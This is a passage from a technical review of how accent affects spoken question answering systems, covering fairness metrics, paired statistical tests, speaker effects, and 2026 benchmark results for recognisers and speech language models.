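Best minus worst is the easiest measure to understand, and it makes System B look fairer, but it uses only the highest and lowest scores. The standard deviation uses all four. System A's scores differ from their average by 6, −6, 0 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 72. Dividing by 3, the number of accents minus one, gives a variance of 24, whose square root is 4.9. By this measure System A is fairer, because two of its scores are exactly average.

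The ratio divides each accent's score by the score for a standard variety, here American English. In *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) prefer it because a gap in points depends on how good a system is to begin with. On one of their sets of written sentences, dialect input lowered the score of the language model Llama by 0.044 and that of another model, Swallow, by 0.050, on a scale from 0 to 1, but Swallow kept a larger share of its score (0.845 against 0.839).

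Accuracy ratios can be misleading for very good systems. If a system is right 98% of the time for one accent and 96% for another, speakers of the second accent get wrong answers twice as often, but the ratio is about 0.98, which makes the two look nearly equal.

The weights in an average determine how much each group's errors affect it, though the average doesn't measure the gap between groups. System B leads by one point with equal weights, but System A leads by 2.4 points with population weights because Scotland's population is relatively small. If System A could no longer understand Scottish speakers at all, its population-weighted average would fall by only one point. In SD-QA, switching from Google's US recogniser to the localised ones left the equally weighted F1 for minimal answers at 33.3 but lowered the population-weighted F1 from 33.2 to 32.7, mostly because answers got worse for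 speakers from northern India.

Faisal and colleagues cite the philosopher John Rawls in support of narrowing gaps. But a developer can narrow a gap by making a system worse for the people it serves best, and Rawls would judge an arrangement by how well the worst-off do. The lowest score, 68 for System A and 70 for System B, fits that idea better than any of the gap measures do.

### The generalised entropy index

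SD-QA's main fairness score is the generalised entropy index, which economists use to measure income inequality. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) proposed using it to compare how unfair algorithms are when they make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan.

Each of n people receives a benefit b, and the average benefit is μ. The index is

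E = 1 / (n × α × (α − 1)) × the sum over all people of [(b / μ)^α − 1]

The constant α determines how sensitive the index is to large benefits. Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments, and Faisal and colleagues follow them. With this value, the index equals half the squared ratio of the benefits' standard deviation to their mean. It is zero if everyone receives the same benefit.

For any division of people into groups, the index is exactly the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the index recomputed after replacing each person's benefit with their group's average. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

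The trouble starts when the benefit is a right or wrong answer. Suppose a share m of the answers is right (benefit 1) and the rest are wrong (benefit 0). The average benefit is m, so each right answer contributes (1/m)² to the average of the squares and each wrong one contributes nothing. That average is therefore m × (1/m²), or 1/m, and the index is

E = ½ × (1/m − 1) = (1 − m) / (2m)

The formula depends only on the average accuracy, m. A system that is right 80% of the time for one group and 60% for another group of the same size has m = 0.7 and a total of 0.214, and so does a system that is right 70% of the time for both. A system that is right half the time for everyone gets 0.5, so it looks more than twice as unfair as the system with the 20-point gap.

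The between-group part does detect the gap, but it is tiny. For the groups at 80% and 60% it is

½ × [(0.8² + 0.6²) / (2 × 0.7²) − 1] = 0.010

That is less than 5% of the total. The rest comes from the mix of right and wrong answers within each group, which any imperfect system would produce.

The between-group part also depends on the sizes of the groups. Speicher and colleagues give an example with 70% of people in one group and 30% in the other. If an algorithm is right for 20% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one, the between-group part is 0.06. Swapping the two rates gives 0.04, although the gap is still 20 points. Splitting groups further can raise this part but never lower it. Measured inequality between groups will therefore be at least as high when a benchmark separates northern from southern India as when it treats India as a single accent.

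### SD-QA's unfairness scores

Faisal and colleagues treat each recorded question as a separate person. That person's benefit is the F1 score of the answer or, for speech recognition, one minus the word error rate (WER). The table shows their question-answering results on the development set.

| Language | Passage selection, total | Between varieties | Minimal answer, total | Between varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
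| English, US recogniser | 0.082 | 0.00016 | 0.078 | 0.00067 |
| Arabic | 0.076 | 0.00012 | 0.076 | 0.00007 |
| Bengali | 0.043 | 0.00070 | 0.047 | 0.00004 |
| Korean | 0.055 | 0.00001 | 0.040 | 0.00002 |
| Kiswahili | 0.089 | 0.00000 | 0.091 | 0.00018 |

They attribute the high totals for English and Arabic to the number of diverse dialects, and the high total for Kiswahili to differences between Kenyan and Tanzanian speakers. Their own breakdown contradicts this, because differences between varieties account for less than 1% of the total in all three languages. Nearly all the rest is variation from one question to the next, and much of that would remain if one person had recorded the whole set.

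The totals are also lower than the formula should give. Selecting a passage is either right or wrong, so with the average English score of 51.7 as m, the total should be about 0.47 instead of 0.082. Giving full credit for a correct "no answer" would raise the average benefit and lower the total, but not to 0.082. About half of the 1,000 English development questions have a gold answer, so a system with this F1 can be right on at most about 76% of all questions, which would still give a total of 0.16. Averaging over several answers before applying the formula would produce lower totals, but Faisal and colleagues describe no such step. Until someone reproduces the calculation, it's safer not to interpret the totals.

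The between-variety figures look more believable. For minimal answers, F1 scores of 44.1 for Kenya and 42.3 for Tanzania should give about 0.0002, close to the published 0.00018. But the 1.8-point difference in F1 is more informative than either of those values.

The appendix to SD-QA gives two conflicting sets of unfairness scores for English speech recognition. Its text reports 0.00191 for the US recogniser and 0.00086 for the localised ones, which would mean that localisation cut unfairness by more than half. Its tables report 0.02456 and 0.02282. An earlier draft by Faisal and colleagues has 0.0245 and 0.0221, close to those in the tables, so the figures in the appendix text are probably a mistake.

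Even the small improvement in the tables is doubtful. The localised total leaves out the American speakers, so it covers ten varieties, while the US recogniser's total covers eleven. Subtracting the within-group unfairness from each total leaves about 0.0003 between varieties for the US recogniser and 0.0007 for the localised ones. Localisation therefore seems to have made recognition less equal across varieties, mainly because WER rose in India, even though total "unfairness" fell slightly.

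### How much can chance change a score?

Suppose that a system would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly for speakers of some accent. On a particular set of 553 questions, the number in VoiceBench's version of SD-QA, it may do a little better or worse because the set happens to contain easier or harder ones. The usual 95% margin for a score p (as a fraction) on n questions is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

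If a system answers 70% of 553 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on its score is 3.8 points. If two accents were tested on different sets of 553 questions, the margin for the difference between their scores would be √2 times as large, or 5.4 points, so a real gap of five points could be indistinguishable from chance.

Parallel recordings reduce the problem because both accents have the same easy and hard questions. A question that the system gets right for both speakers, or wrong for both, adds nothing to the gap. Only the questions whose outcome changes matter. If 10% of them do, the margin is approximately

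1.96 × √(0.10 / 553) = 2.6 points

That margin of error is half what it would be if each accent had its own set of questions. Without parallel recordings, a benchmark would need more than 2,300 questions per accent to be as precise.

### Paired tests

McNemar's test uses only the questions that change. Say a system answers 397 of the 553 questions correctly for an Australian recording and 378 for a Nigerian one, a gap of 3.4 points. It is right for both on 360 questions, right only for the Australian on 37 and right only for the Nigerian on 18. If accent made no difference, those 55 questions should split about evenly. The test statistic is

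(37 − 18)² / (37 + 18) = 6.6

Chance produces a value above 3.84 in about 5% of comparisons, so the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the analysis ignored the pairing, the 3.4-point gap would have a margin of error of 5.4 points and would not be significant.

The paired bootstrap answers the same question by simulation, and it also works for scores with partial credit, such as F1:

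1. Draw 553 questions at random from the 553, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will appear twice or more and others will be missing.
2. For every question drawn, take the results for both accents.
3. Calculate the gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval.

For the example above, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 6 points. Drawing the two accents' results separately would ignore the pairing and make the interval about twice as wide.

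Held and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare systems on the same accent. To test whether one system has a smaller accent gap than another, a researcher can resample the questions, keeping all four results for each question together (two systems, two accents), and calculate the difference between the gaps each time. This comparison needs more data than measuring a single gap with the same precision. If the two systems' errors are unrelated and each gap has a margin of error of 2.6 points, the difference between the gaps has a margin of 3.7 points.

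### Why the best and worst of eleven accents always differ

Both tests assume that the researcher chose the two accents before seeing the scores. Choosing the best and worst accents afterwards exaggerates the gap. If a system were equally accurate on eleven accents, but for any two of them it answered 10% of the 553 questions correctly in only one, the best score would still be about three points above the worst on average.

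In 2021 the cascade with Google's US recogniser scored 2.6 points higher on its best English variety than on its worst, on roughly 1,000 questions. Under the same assumption, chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.2 points. The comparison is rough because the scores are F1 and Faisal and colleagues did not publish how many answers changed. WER and F1 were closely related, which suggests that some of the differences were real, but the size of the gap is weak evidence for them.

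Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this exaggeration affects all the common measures of differences between groups, including best minus worst, the ratio of best to worst, the variance and the entropy index. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. Every measure overstated the true differences, and did so more when the groups were smaller and more numerous. Best minus worst is therefore a poor way to compare SD-QA's languages. If every variety had the same number of questions and there were no true differences, eleven English varieties would on average show a gap nearly three times as large as two Kiswahili ones.

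Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the average squared standard error, which is p × (1 − p) / n for each group. System A in the first table has a variance of 24. With 553 questions per accent, the correction is about 3.4, which lowers the standard deviation from 4.9 to 4.5. With 50 questions per accent, the correction would be 38, which is more than the variance, so the best estimate of the true differences would be zero. The formula assumes that each group has its own questions, so it subtracts too much for parallel recordings.

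Bootstrapping these measures in the ordinary way makes the problem worse because resampling adds a second source of noise to the scores. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally accurate groups of 50 people and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. In 1,000 repetitions, none of the intervals contained the true value of zero. Correcting the resampled data for only one source of noise did no better. When they corrected for both, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

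Testing every pair of accents has a similar problem. Eleven accents make 55 pairs, and even if none of them truly differed, two or three gaps would on average be significant at the 5% level. Comparing ten accents with one reference accent chosen in advance requires only ten tests, and a researcher can use a stricter threshold for each, such as 0.5% instead of 5%.

### Why a few speakers matter more than many questions

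The calculations so far treat the 553 recordings of an accent as if each came from a different person. With five speakers, each person records about 110 questions. If one speaker mumbles or has a bad microphone, the answers to all 110 get worse, and adding more questions from the same person won't help.

Statisticians describe this with the within-speaker correlation ρ, which is zero if two recordings by the same person are no more alike in outcome than recordings by two different people with that accent. With k recordings per speaker, the variance of the accent's score grows by a factor of

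1 + (k − 1) × ρ

With 110 recordings per speaker, a correlation as small as 0.02 multiplies the variance by about 3.2 and widens the margin for one accent from 3.8 to 6.8 points. At 70% accuracy, this correlation means that speakers' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. This spread is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since the two Indian speakers in *NoiseQA* were almost 27 points apart.

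Pairing the questions does not remove these differences, because the Australian and Nigerian recordings of a question still come from different people. The table shows the 95% margins for 553 questions, with 70% accuracy, a within-speaker correlation of 0.02 and 10% of outcomes changing.

| Speakers per accent | Margin for one accent | Margin for a paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
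| 10 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 553 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

With five speakers, doubling the number of questions would lower the margin for the difference only from 8.4 to 8.2 points, while doubling the number of speakers would lower it to 6.2. The margins for five speakers are also too narrow, because five people give only a rough estimate of how much speakers vary. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.3, the usual adjustment for two groups of five, raises the 8.4-point margin to almost ten points.

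The system did 3.4 points better on the Australian recordings than on the Nigerian ones, and for these ten people the difference is significant by McNemar's test. For Australians and Nigerians in general, the 95% interval runs from 5 points in the Nigerians' favour to 12 points in the Australians', so the result doesn't establish which group the system serves better. Generalizing beyond the recorded speakers also increases the gap that chance produces between the best and worst of eleven equally well-served accents, from about three points to almost ten.

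Comparing two systems on the same recordings is easier because a speaker's bad microphone, for example, lowers both systems' scores, so part of the speaker effect cancels. SD-QA is therefore better suited to checking whether a new system narrows the gap for these speakers than to measuring the gap for a whole region.

### A model with speakers and questions

A mixed-effects model can account for speakers and questions at the same time. In its simplest form, for one system,

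log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + accent + speaker + question

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a right answer and the probability of a wrong one. Modeling them keeps predicted probabilities between 0% and 100%. The researcher wants to estimate the accent terms. The model treats the speakers and questions as random samples, from people with each accent and from possible questions, and estimates how much results vary between speakers and between questions.

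SD-QA needs a model of this kind because the speakers of each variety divided the questions among themselves. If a system scores 60% on one Nigerian speaker's questions and 75% on another's, the first speaker may have had harder questions. The model can estimate each question's difficulty from its other ten recordings. It can also estimate how much speakers vary by pooling all 53 English speakers in the test set, since the six Nigerians alone are too few for a reliable estimate. Pooling assumes that speakers vary about equally within every accent.

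Researchers can test whether one system's gap is smaller than another's by adding to the model a term for the system and one for each combination of system and accent. The speaker and question effects then need to vary by system too, because one recogniser may make errors on a voice that another transcribes well.

Faisal and colleagues do not mention effects for individual speakers or questions when they describe their 2021 mixed model. A new analysis would not need new recordings, because their published files link each recording to a speaker ID and include the transcripts. However, no model can separate accent from gender or age if all the speakers of an accent are women or all are under 30.

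### What to report

A useful report gives the scores for every accent and enough detail for readers to check the uncertainty. For the invented comparison of Australian and Nigerian recordings, it could look like this:

| | Australia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 5 | 5 |
| Correct answers | 397 of 553 (71.8%) | 378 of 553 (68.4%) |
| Lowest and highest speaker score | 65%, 79% | 59%, 77% |
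| Correct for this accent only | 37 | 18 |
| Gap | 3.4 points | |
| 95% interval for these speakers | 0.8 to 6 points | |
| 95% interval for the accents | −5 to 12 points | |

The range of speaker scores helps show when one person is responsible for most of a gap, but some spread is normal because a score from 110 questions has a margin of error of almost nine points. Researchers should state in the text which accent they chose as the reference, whether they chose it before seeing the results, how many accents they compared, and how they graded the answers. If a system can answer the same recording differently each time, they should also run the test several times and report how much the gap changes.

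Publishing the result for every recording, with an anonymous speaker number, is more useful than publishing any summary measure. Other researchers can then compute the measure they prefer and combine the results with those of new speakers from the same places.

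## At which step does an accented question go wrong?

To answer a spoken question, a system has to recognise the words, work out what the speaker wants, and find or recall the answer. In a cascade, the language model receives only the transcript, so an accent gap has to start with recognition. If a Scot and a Nigerian ask a question and the transcripts are identical, the model gets the same input from both. The later steps can still widen or narrow the gap, depending on how well the language model handles a faulty transcript.

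Researchers can measure the loss by calculating a separate text-speech gap for each accent. Suppose a cascade answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in writing, 76 from Australian recordings and 68 from Nigerian ones. Speech plays no part in the 20 questions it fails in writing. Recognition errors account for four more wrong answers with the Australian recordings and twelve more with the Nigerian ones, which explains the whole eight-point gap between the accents. Reading the transcripts of the questions it answered correctly only in writing helps to separate recognition from interpretation. A better language model might have answered correctly if a person can still tell from the transcript what the speaker wanted, but even a very good one would have to guess if the transcript is missing the name the question was about.

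A speech language model has no transcript to read, but a researcher can ask it to transcribe the recording as well as answer the question. If it transcribes a Kenyan's question correctly but answers it wrongly, and answers correctly when an Australian asks the same question, the error probably arose after recognition. This check is rough because the model may process a recording differently when transcribing it than when answering the question.

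The share of failures due to recognition varies a lot with the task. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, gave a language model 594 requests to carry out, such as changing a temperature setting. It chose the right action for 82.3% of the original texts and 74.9% of Whisper's transcripts, so roughly 70% of the failures with Whisper would have happened with the original text too. Transcription caused a larger share of failures in *τ-Elicitation* (2026), where voice agents had to collect details such as names and medicines from simulated callers. Human reviewers attributed 81 failed calls to the agent, 42 of them to transcription and 16 to faulty logic.

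### Accented English in 2026

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes ten hours of YouTube recordings, mostly of spontaneous conversation, for each of six English accents, transcribed by paid annotators. The table shows the word error rate (WER), in percent, for seven of the 15 systems tested.

| Recogniser | Indian | Filipino | Singaporean | Chinese | Japanese | Scottish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
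| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 7.04 | 10.81 | 12.44 | 14.62 | 21.52 | 24.29 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 7.21 | 11.73 | 12.47 | 12.98 | 15.67 | 24.27 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.91 | 13.68 | 14.02 | 17.28 | 17.55 | 27.24 |
| Google Chirp 3 | 8.11 | 11.96 | 16.56 | 16.76 | 18.69 | 31.32 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 8.31 | 15.79 | 16.34 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 34.43 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.00 | 12.95 | 14.34 | 17.35 | 21.48 | 28.22 |
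| GPT-4o Transcribe | 17.12 | 38.04 | 35.85 | 66.12 | 38.57 | 43.57 |

On the YouTube recordings, Scottish English had the highest WER in 12 of the 15 systems, and even the best of them got almost a quarter of the words wrong. Indian English had the lowest WER in 14. On SD-QA's recordings, by contrast, Indian speakers ranked near the bottom and Scottish speakers did well. The Scots in SD-QA were reading short questions aloud, while those on YouTube were mostly chatting, which is faster, less careful and may include Scots words.

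The speakers, topics and microphones differ from one accent to the next, so the Indian videos may simply have better sound. Tu and colleagues describe a gap between standard and accented English, but they tested no standard accent under the same conditions, so their figures can't show how large it is.

A second study shows how much the choice of recordings matters. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on sentences that volunteers had read aloud for Common Voice. Indian and African accents were the hardest for all nine. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 19.0 on the Indian recordings, more than twice its figure in *GigaSpeechBench*.

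About half of Whisper's errors on those recordings were words nobody had said. It transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", and it turned a sentence about an officer named Boyd into "the 1st day of the" repeated over and over. These insertions equalled 9.6% of the words spoken, compared with 1.0% for American speakers. The medium-sized Whisper inserted far fewer words and had a lower WER (13.2), so a larger recogniser isn't always better for a given accent. Invented sentences are especially harmful in question answering because they read fluently and give the language model no sign of an error.

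Ginjala and colleagues also found that, among three recognisers of similar size, those that compressed the sound more before passing it to the language model had wider accent gaps. This is some evidence that the speech encoder matters, though the three recognisers also differ in other ways.

### CavaBench

None of these tests covers what happens after transcription. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) followed accented speech through to the result, using *CavaBench*, a set of spoken banking queries recorded at the British bank NatWest. They wrote 200 queries about spending, budgets and shops, and 90 people each read at least 20 of them aloud in a quiet setting. After quality checks, 2,919 recordings remained.

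Haq and colleagues sorted the speakers by self-described accent into four groups of roughly 20 to 26 people: Scottish, Southern English, Other British and Non-British. "Other British" combines Northern Irish, Welsh, Mancunian, Yorkshire and Midlands accents. Each group has about four or five times as many speakers as a typical English variety in SD-QA's test set, so one unusual speaker affects a group's results less. But each person read only a sample of the queries, so the groups can't be compared query by query.

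The same language model, Gemma 4, turned each recogniser's transcript into a tool call, a structured request that the bank's software can run. The call has fields for the quantity to calculate, the time period, the grouping, any filter (such as one shop) and any comparison. A call counts as correct only if all five fields match the gold answer. Haq and colleagues made the gold answers by running a language model ten times on each written query, taking the most common result and inspecting it by hand.

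They also added noise, echo, competing voices and telephone distortion to the recordings. The table shows WER in percent, averaged over the clean recordings and five kinds of degraded ones.

| Recogniser | Scottish | Southern English | Other British | Non-British | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, whole recording | 11.4 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, in one-second pieces | 22.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 15.2 |
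| Cohere | 14.8 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Parakeet | 15.5 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 16.2 | 16.6 |
| Whisper Turbo | 16.1 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 14.9 | 16.7 |
| Nemotron | 17.4 | 17.4 | 19.7 | 18.1 | 18.2 |

Across the 11 recogniser versions tested, word error rate and task accuracy had a correlation of −0.93, so recognisers with fewer errors nearly always led to more correct tool calls. The correlation was only −0.29 for Scottish speakers, compared with −0.87 to −0.98 for the other three groups. Across English varieties, SD-QA's first results showed a pattern similar to the overall one.

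The weak Scottish correlation of −0.29 comes largely from one recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, when it received the audio one second at a time to imitate live transcription. This nearly doubled its WER for Scottish speakers, from 11.4 to 22.2, but raised it by less than three points for everyone else. Its task accuracy can't have fallen to match, or the correlation would have stayed strong. With only 11 data points, one recogniser that makes many errors but still gets good results can hide the trend in the other ten. The correlation is therefore poor evidence about Scottish speech in general, and the same recogniser handled Scottish speakers about as well as the others when it received whole recordings.

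Haq and colleagues explain how a recogniser can make many errors and still be useful. When Qwen3-ASR processed audio in one-second pieces with a competing voice in the background, it had a WER of 49.8, the worst in the study, yet 67% of its tool calls were correct. Most of its errors were extra filler words, and it kept words such as "groceries" more often than some recognisers with a lower WER.

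The Other British group had the lowest task accuracy in most conditions with every recogniser. Haq and colleagues conclude that the variety of accents is a harder problem than any one accent. Their results don't establish this, because a group average can't show whether accuracy was slightly lower for all five accents or much lower for one. The group has only about 20 speakers, or about four per accent.

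Even on clean recordings, 21.9% of the tool calls were wrong. Haq and colleagues give no score for the original written queries, so it's unclear how many of these failures came from speech recognition and how many from the language model.

### Why a shop name costs more than a filler word

One *CavaBench* query is "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" The tool call stays the same if the recogniser drops "have", but if it drops "Tesco", the assistant can't tell which shop the customer meant and has to ask again or report spending at every shop. One recogniser transcribed this query as "Hi Monte Santesco last year", and the language model produced no tool call.

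Such losses were common. One well-known British retailer's name appeared correctly in only 56.3% of the transcripts that should have contained it and was missing from another 24.4%. "Last quarter" was correct in 43.3%, and sometimes became "last water". These figures combine all the accents and noise conditions, so they show which words are often mistranscribed but not how much accent contributes.

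Errors that produce a wrong answer are worse for the customer than errors that produce no answer. If the recogniser drops the shop's name and the assistant fails to respond, the customer can try again. But recognisers also confused "sixty" with "sixteen" or "six". A customer who asks about 60 days of spending can then get a total for six days, with no sign of a mistake.

Wang and colleagues measured how much errors in different kinds of words reduce the accuracy of a language model's actions. They took 210 written requests and made several versions of each, with one wrong word per version, such as a number or a name. In "Set the temperature to 22", for instance, changing "the" to "a" is harmless, but changing "22" to "32" sets the wrong temperature. The table shows the drop in accuracy for each kind of error, in percentage points.

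| Word affected | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 |
| Number or date | 21.9 |
| Name | 17.1 |
| Word that shows what the user wants done | 12.4 |
| Other detail of the request | 9.5 |
| Function word | 2.9 |
| Other unimportant word | 1.4 |

These errors all raise WER equally, so a recogniser that makes one error per request could be nearly harmless or could reduce the number of correct actions by a quarter. Two accents with the same WER can also lead to different results if one of them makes names harder to recognise.

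Errors in words other than names and numbers can also matter. A *CavaBench* speaker said "List purchases over £600 in the last 90 days", and the recogniser transcribed this as "This purchase is over six hundred pounds in the last ninety days". The amount and period are right, but the request has become a statement, and the language model did nothing with it.

### When the system has to search

Losing a name is especially harmful when the system uses the transcript to search for information. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)*, Allauzen, Bagby and colleagues (2026) at Google compared answering from a supplied passage with searching for one, using spoken questions in many languages. When Gemini 2.5 Flash already had the right passage, its F1 score was 0.581 with the correct text of the question and 0.587 with Whisper's transcript, so recognition errors made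 no real difference. When the system had to find the passage, its search score fell from 0.798 with the correct text to 0.662 with the transcript. The cascade tested on SD-QA in 2021 had the easier task, because it was given the right article.

The search can also widen an accent gap. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) had synthetic voices with American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian accents read questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Whisper transcribed them, and on one question set its WER was 9.4 for the American voice and 14.5 for the Nigerian one. A simple search system scored 57.4 with the American voice and 51.3 with the Nigerian one. A more elaborate system, which linked names across pages and wrote its own follow-up searches, scored 68.8 and 58.8. Both scores rose, but the gap between them grew from 6 points to 10.

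One question asks whether the director of *Hanuman Patal Vijay* or the director of another film was born first. Whisper transcribed the first title as "Honourable Peter Vijay" when the Nigerian voice read the question. The simple system chose the wrong film. A system that linked names but searched only once could still use "Vijay" to find the right part of its collection, and it received half credit. The most elaborate system used "Honourable Peter Vijay" in its follow-up searches and received no credit.

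On the question set this example comes from, 94% of the answers that the simple system lost with the synthetic Nigerian voice involved a garbled name, partly because the questions are full of names. The problem also occurs with real voices. When Bao gave Whisper 500 recordings of Nigerian speakers, it got at least one name wrong in 52% of the recordings that contained one.

### Changed sounds and changed grammar

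An experiment in *VoiceBench* shows how differently systems react to unusual sounds and unusual grammar. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o add typical speech errors to written requests, then had Google's text-to-speech software read them aloud. "What's the placebo phenomenon?" became "What's the placebo phenomemon?" with a mispronunciation and "What's the placebo phenomenon is?" with a grammatical error.

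Mispronunciations lowered the average score of six systems from 3.74 to 2.98 out of 5, a drop of 20%. Grammatical errors lowered it to 3.64, a drop of less than 3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models handle bad grammar better because it is common in the written text they are trained on, whereas misrecognised words are rare there.

The experiment doesn't measure the effect of an accent, because the synthetic voice had the same accent throughout. It stumbled over particular words, whereas a person with an accent pronounces sounds consistently, in a way that a recogniser can learn. The grammatical errors also differ from dialect grammar, which has rules that the language model may or may not have learned. Still, the results suggest that recognition is the weaker step when the speaker's words are standard and only the sounds are unusual.

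The same experiment includes questions in which speakers correct themselves, which mainly test interpretation. In "What's the nocebo I mean, the placebo phenomenon?", a system can recognise every word and still explain the wrong phenomenon. These corrections lowered the score of the cascade with Llama by 3%, and that of LLaMA-Omni, a speech language model that uses the same text model, by 18%.

### Can a better language model repair the transcript?

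If most of the loss came from interpretation, stronger language models should lose less. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, tested this with 1,500 Korean questions. A synthetic voice read each question, the researchers added background noise at seven levels, and Whisper transcribed the result. Four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters then answered from a written passage.

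The models' F1 scores on the original questions ranged from 0.663 to 0.870, but noise affected them similarly. They all kept about 96 or 97% of their score in moderate noise, and between 63 and 71% in the heaviest noise, when Whisper got half the characters wrong. The weakest model kept the largest share. Jung and Choi conclude that most of the damage happens in recognition, and that a stronger language model can do little about it.

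Jung and Choi's analysis of single characters helps explain why. Many Korean words of Chinese origin are built from one-syllable parts, each written as one character, so a small mishearing can produce a different word. For example, Whisper transcribed a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty as one about the "first dynasty". On the 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, the smallest language model's F1 score was 0.647, compared with 0.819 on the full set of correct questions. The wrong characters may not account for the whole difference, because the questions Whisper misheard may have been harder to begin with.

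Adding a warning to the prompt didn't help either. Jung and Choi told the language models that the question might contain recognition errors and that they should infer what the speaker meant, but the two largest models' scores barely changed and one of the smaller models did worse. Bao tried to repair names by replacing them with similar-sounding ones from the search collection, which recovered at most 11% of the loss with the Nigerian voice.

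These results seem to conflict with *VoiceBench*, where recognition errors hurt a cascade less with GPT-4o than with a much smaller Llama model. The kind of error may explain the difference. A model with more knowledge can guess that "raised" should be "razed" in a question about a fire, but if "Qing" has become "first", the sentence still makes sense and the model has little reason to suspect a mistake. Accented speech produces both kinds of error, so a better language model will probably narrow an accent gap but not close it.

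### Transcribing first or using the sound directly

A speech language model might avoid these losses, since it doesn't have to produce a single transcript before it starts to answer. This advantage was mostly theoretical in 2024, when both cascades in *VoiceBench* did much better than every openly available speech model. The cascade with Llama also handled noise best, and Chen and colleagues suggest that transcribing first removes some of the noise before it reaches the language model.

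More recent results are mixed. A fair comparison needs the same language model in both designs, so Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, paired Whisper with the text model inside each of three speech language models. One of them, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so those errors arose in the last step and would have happened with any accent. Billa also found the words of the transcript in the model's internal states, which suggests that some speech language models in effect transcribe the question anyway.

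Billa's cascades held up better than the speech language models when other people were talking in the background as loudly as the speaker. A cascade with Whisper lost 0.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the task, while the speech language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of the three tasks.

Jung and Choi found the opposite in Korean. They compared a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech language model built on the same text model. Qwen2.5-Omni's F1 score was 0.850 on clean recordings and 0.630 in the heaviest noise, while the cascade's fell from 0.813 to 0.518. But the speech model scored higher on clean recordings than the cascade's text model did on the original written questions (0.819), so part of its lead must come from something other than better recognition, probably its additional training. The lead tripled as the noise increased, and that increase is more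 likely to come from using the sound directly.

The choice of model probably explains much of the disagreement, and the kind of noise can't explain all of it. A second study by Choi, Jung and colleagues, *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni with matching cascades on three sets of English commands. The background noise was other people talking, as in Billa's tests, but the Qwen models still beat their cascades at identifying the type of request. With loud background talk, the larger Qwen model was right 59.5% of the time and its cascade 50.7%.

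The speech models were less reliable with exact details. On one set of commands, the smaller model and its cascade were about equally good at picking out names and values in noise. Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the speech model got it right. But when someone asked for rap music, Whisper transcribed the request correctly, while the speech model recognised a request for music but selected rock. This weakness could cancel out the speech models' advantage on questions about a particular shop or film.

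Results for Google's models don't settle the matter either. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified requests better from Whisper's transcripts (77.6%) than from the audio (75.2%), but the newer Gemini 3 Flash did better with the audio (80.1%) than with transcripts from another recogniser (78.5%). Both did best with the correct text. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (Ogunremi, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2026) compared systems across 23 languages and found that a cascade beat the openly available speech models but lost to most of the commercial ones. The systems used different language models, so the commercial ones may have won only because they wrote better answers.

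Neither speech language models nor cascades are clearly better overall, and there is even less evidence about how they compare on accents. Billa, Jung and Choi varied the noise, which hides parts of the sound more or less at random, while an accent changes particular sounds consistently. A direct test would play SD-QA's eleven English varieties to a speech language model and to a cascade with the same text model, then compare how much each system's accuracy varies by accent.

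### What fine-tuning achieved

If the loss starts with recognition, training the recogniser on accented speech should help. Haq and colleagues tried this with two small recognisers, Nemotron and Parakeet, using the bank's own recordings of financial queries in various British accents.

| Recogniser | Average WER | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, before | 18.2 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron, after | 16.1 | 1.5 |
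| Parakeet, before | 16.6 | 2.7 |
| Parakeet, after | 16.5 | 1.7 |

Nemotron improved for all four groups, and its share of correct tool calls on clean recordings rose from 75.5% to 78.2%. Parakeet's accent gap also narrowed, but its task accuracy didn't improve, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have mistaken this for a success. Parakeet's WER fell by 1.1 points for the Other British group, rose by 0.4 for the Non-British group and hardly changed for the rest.

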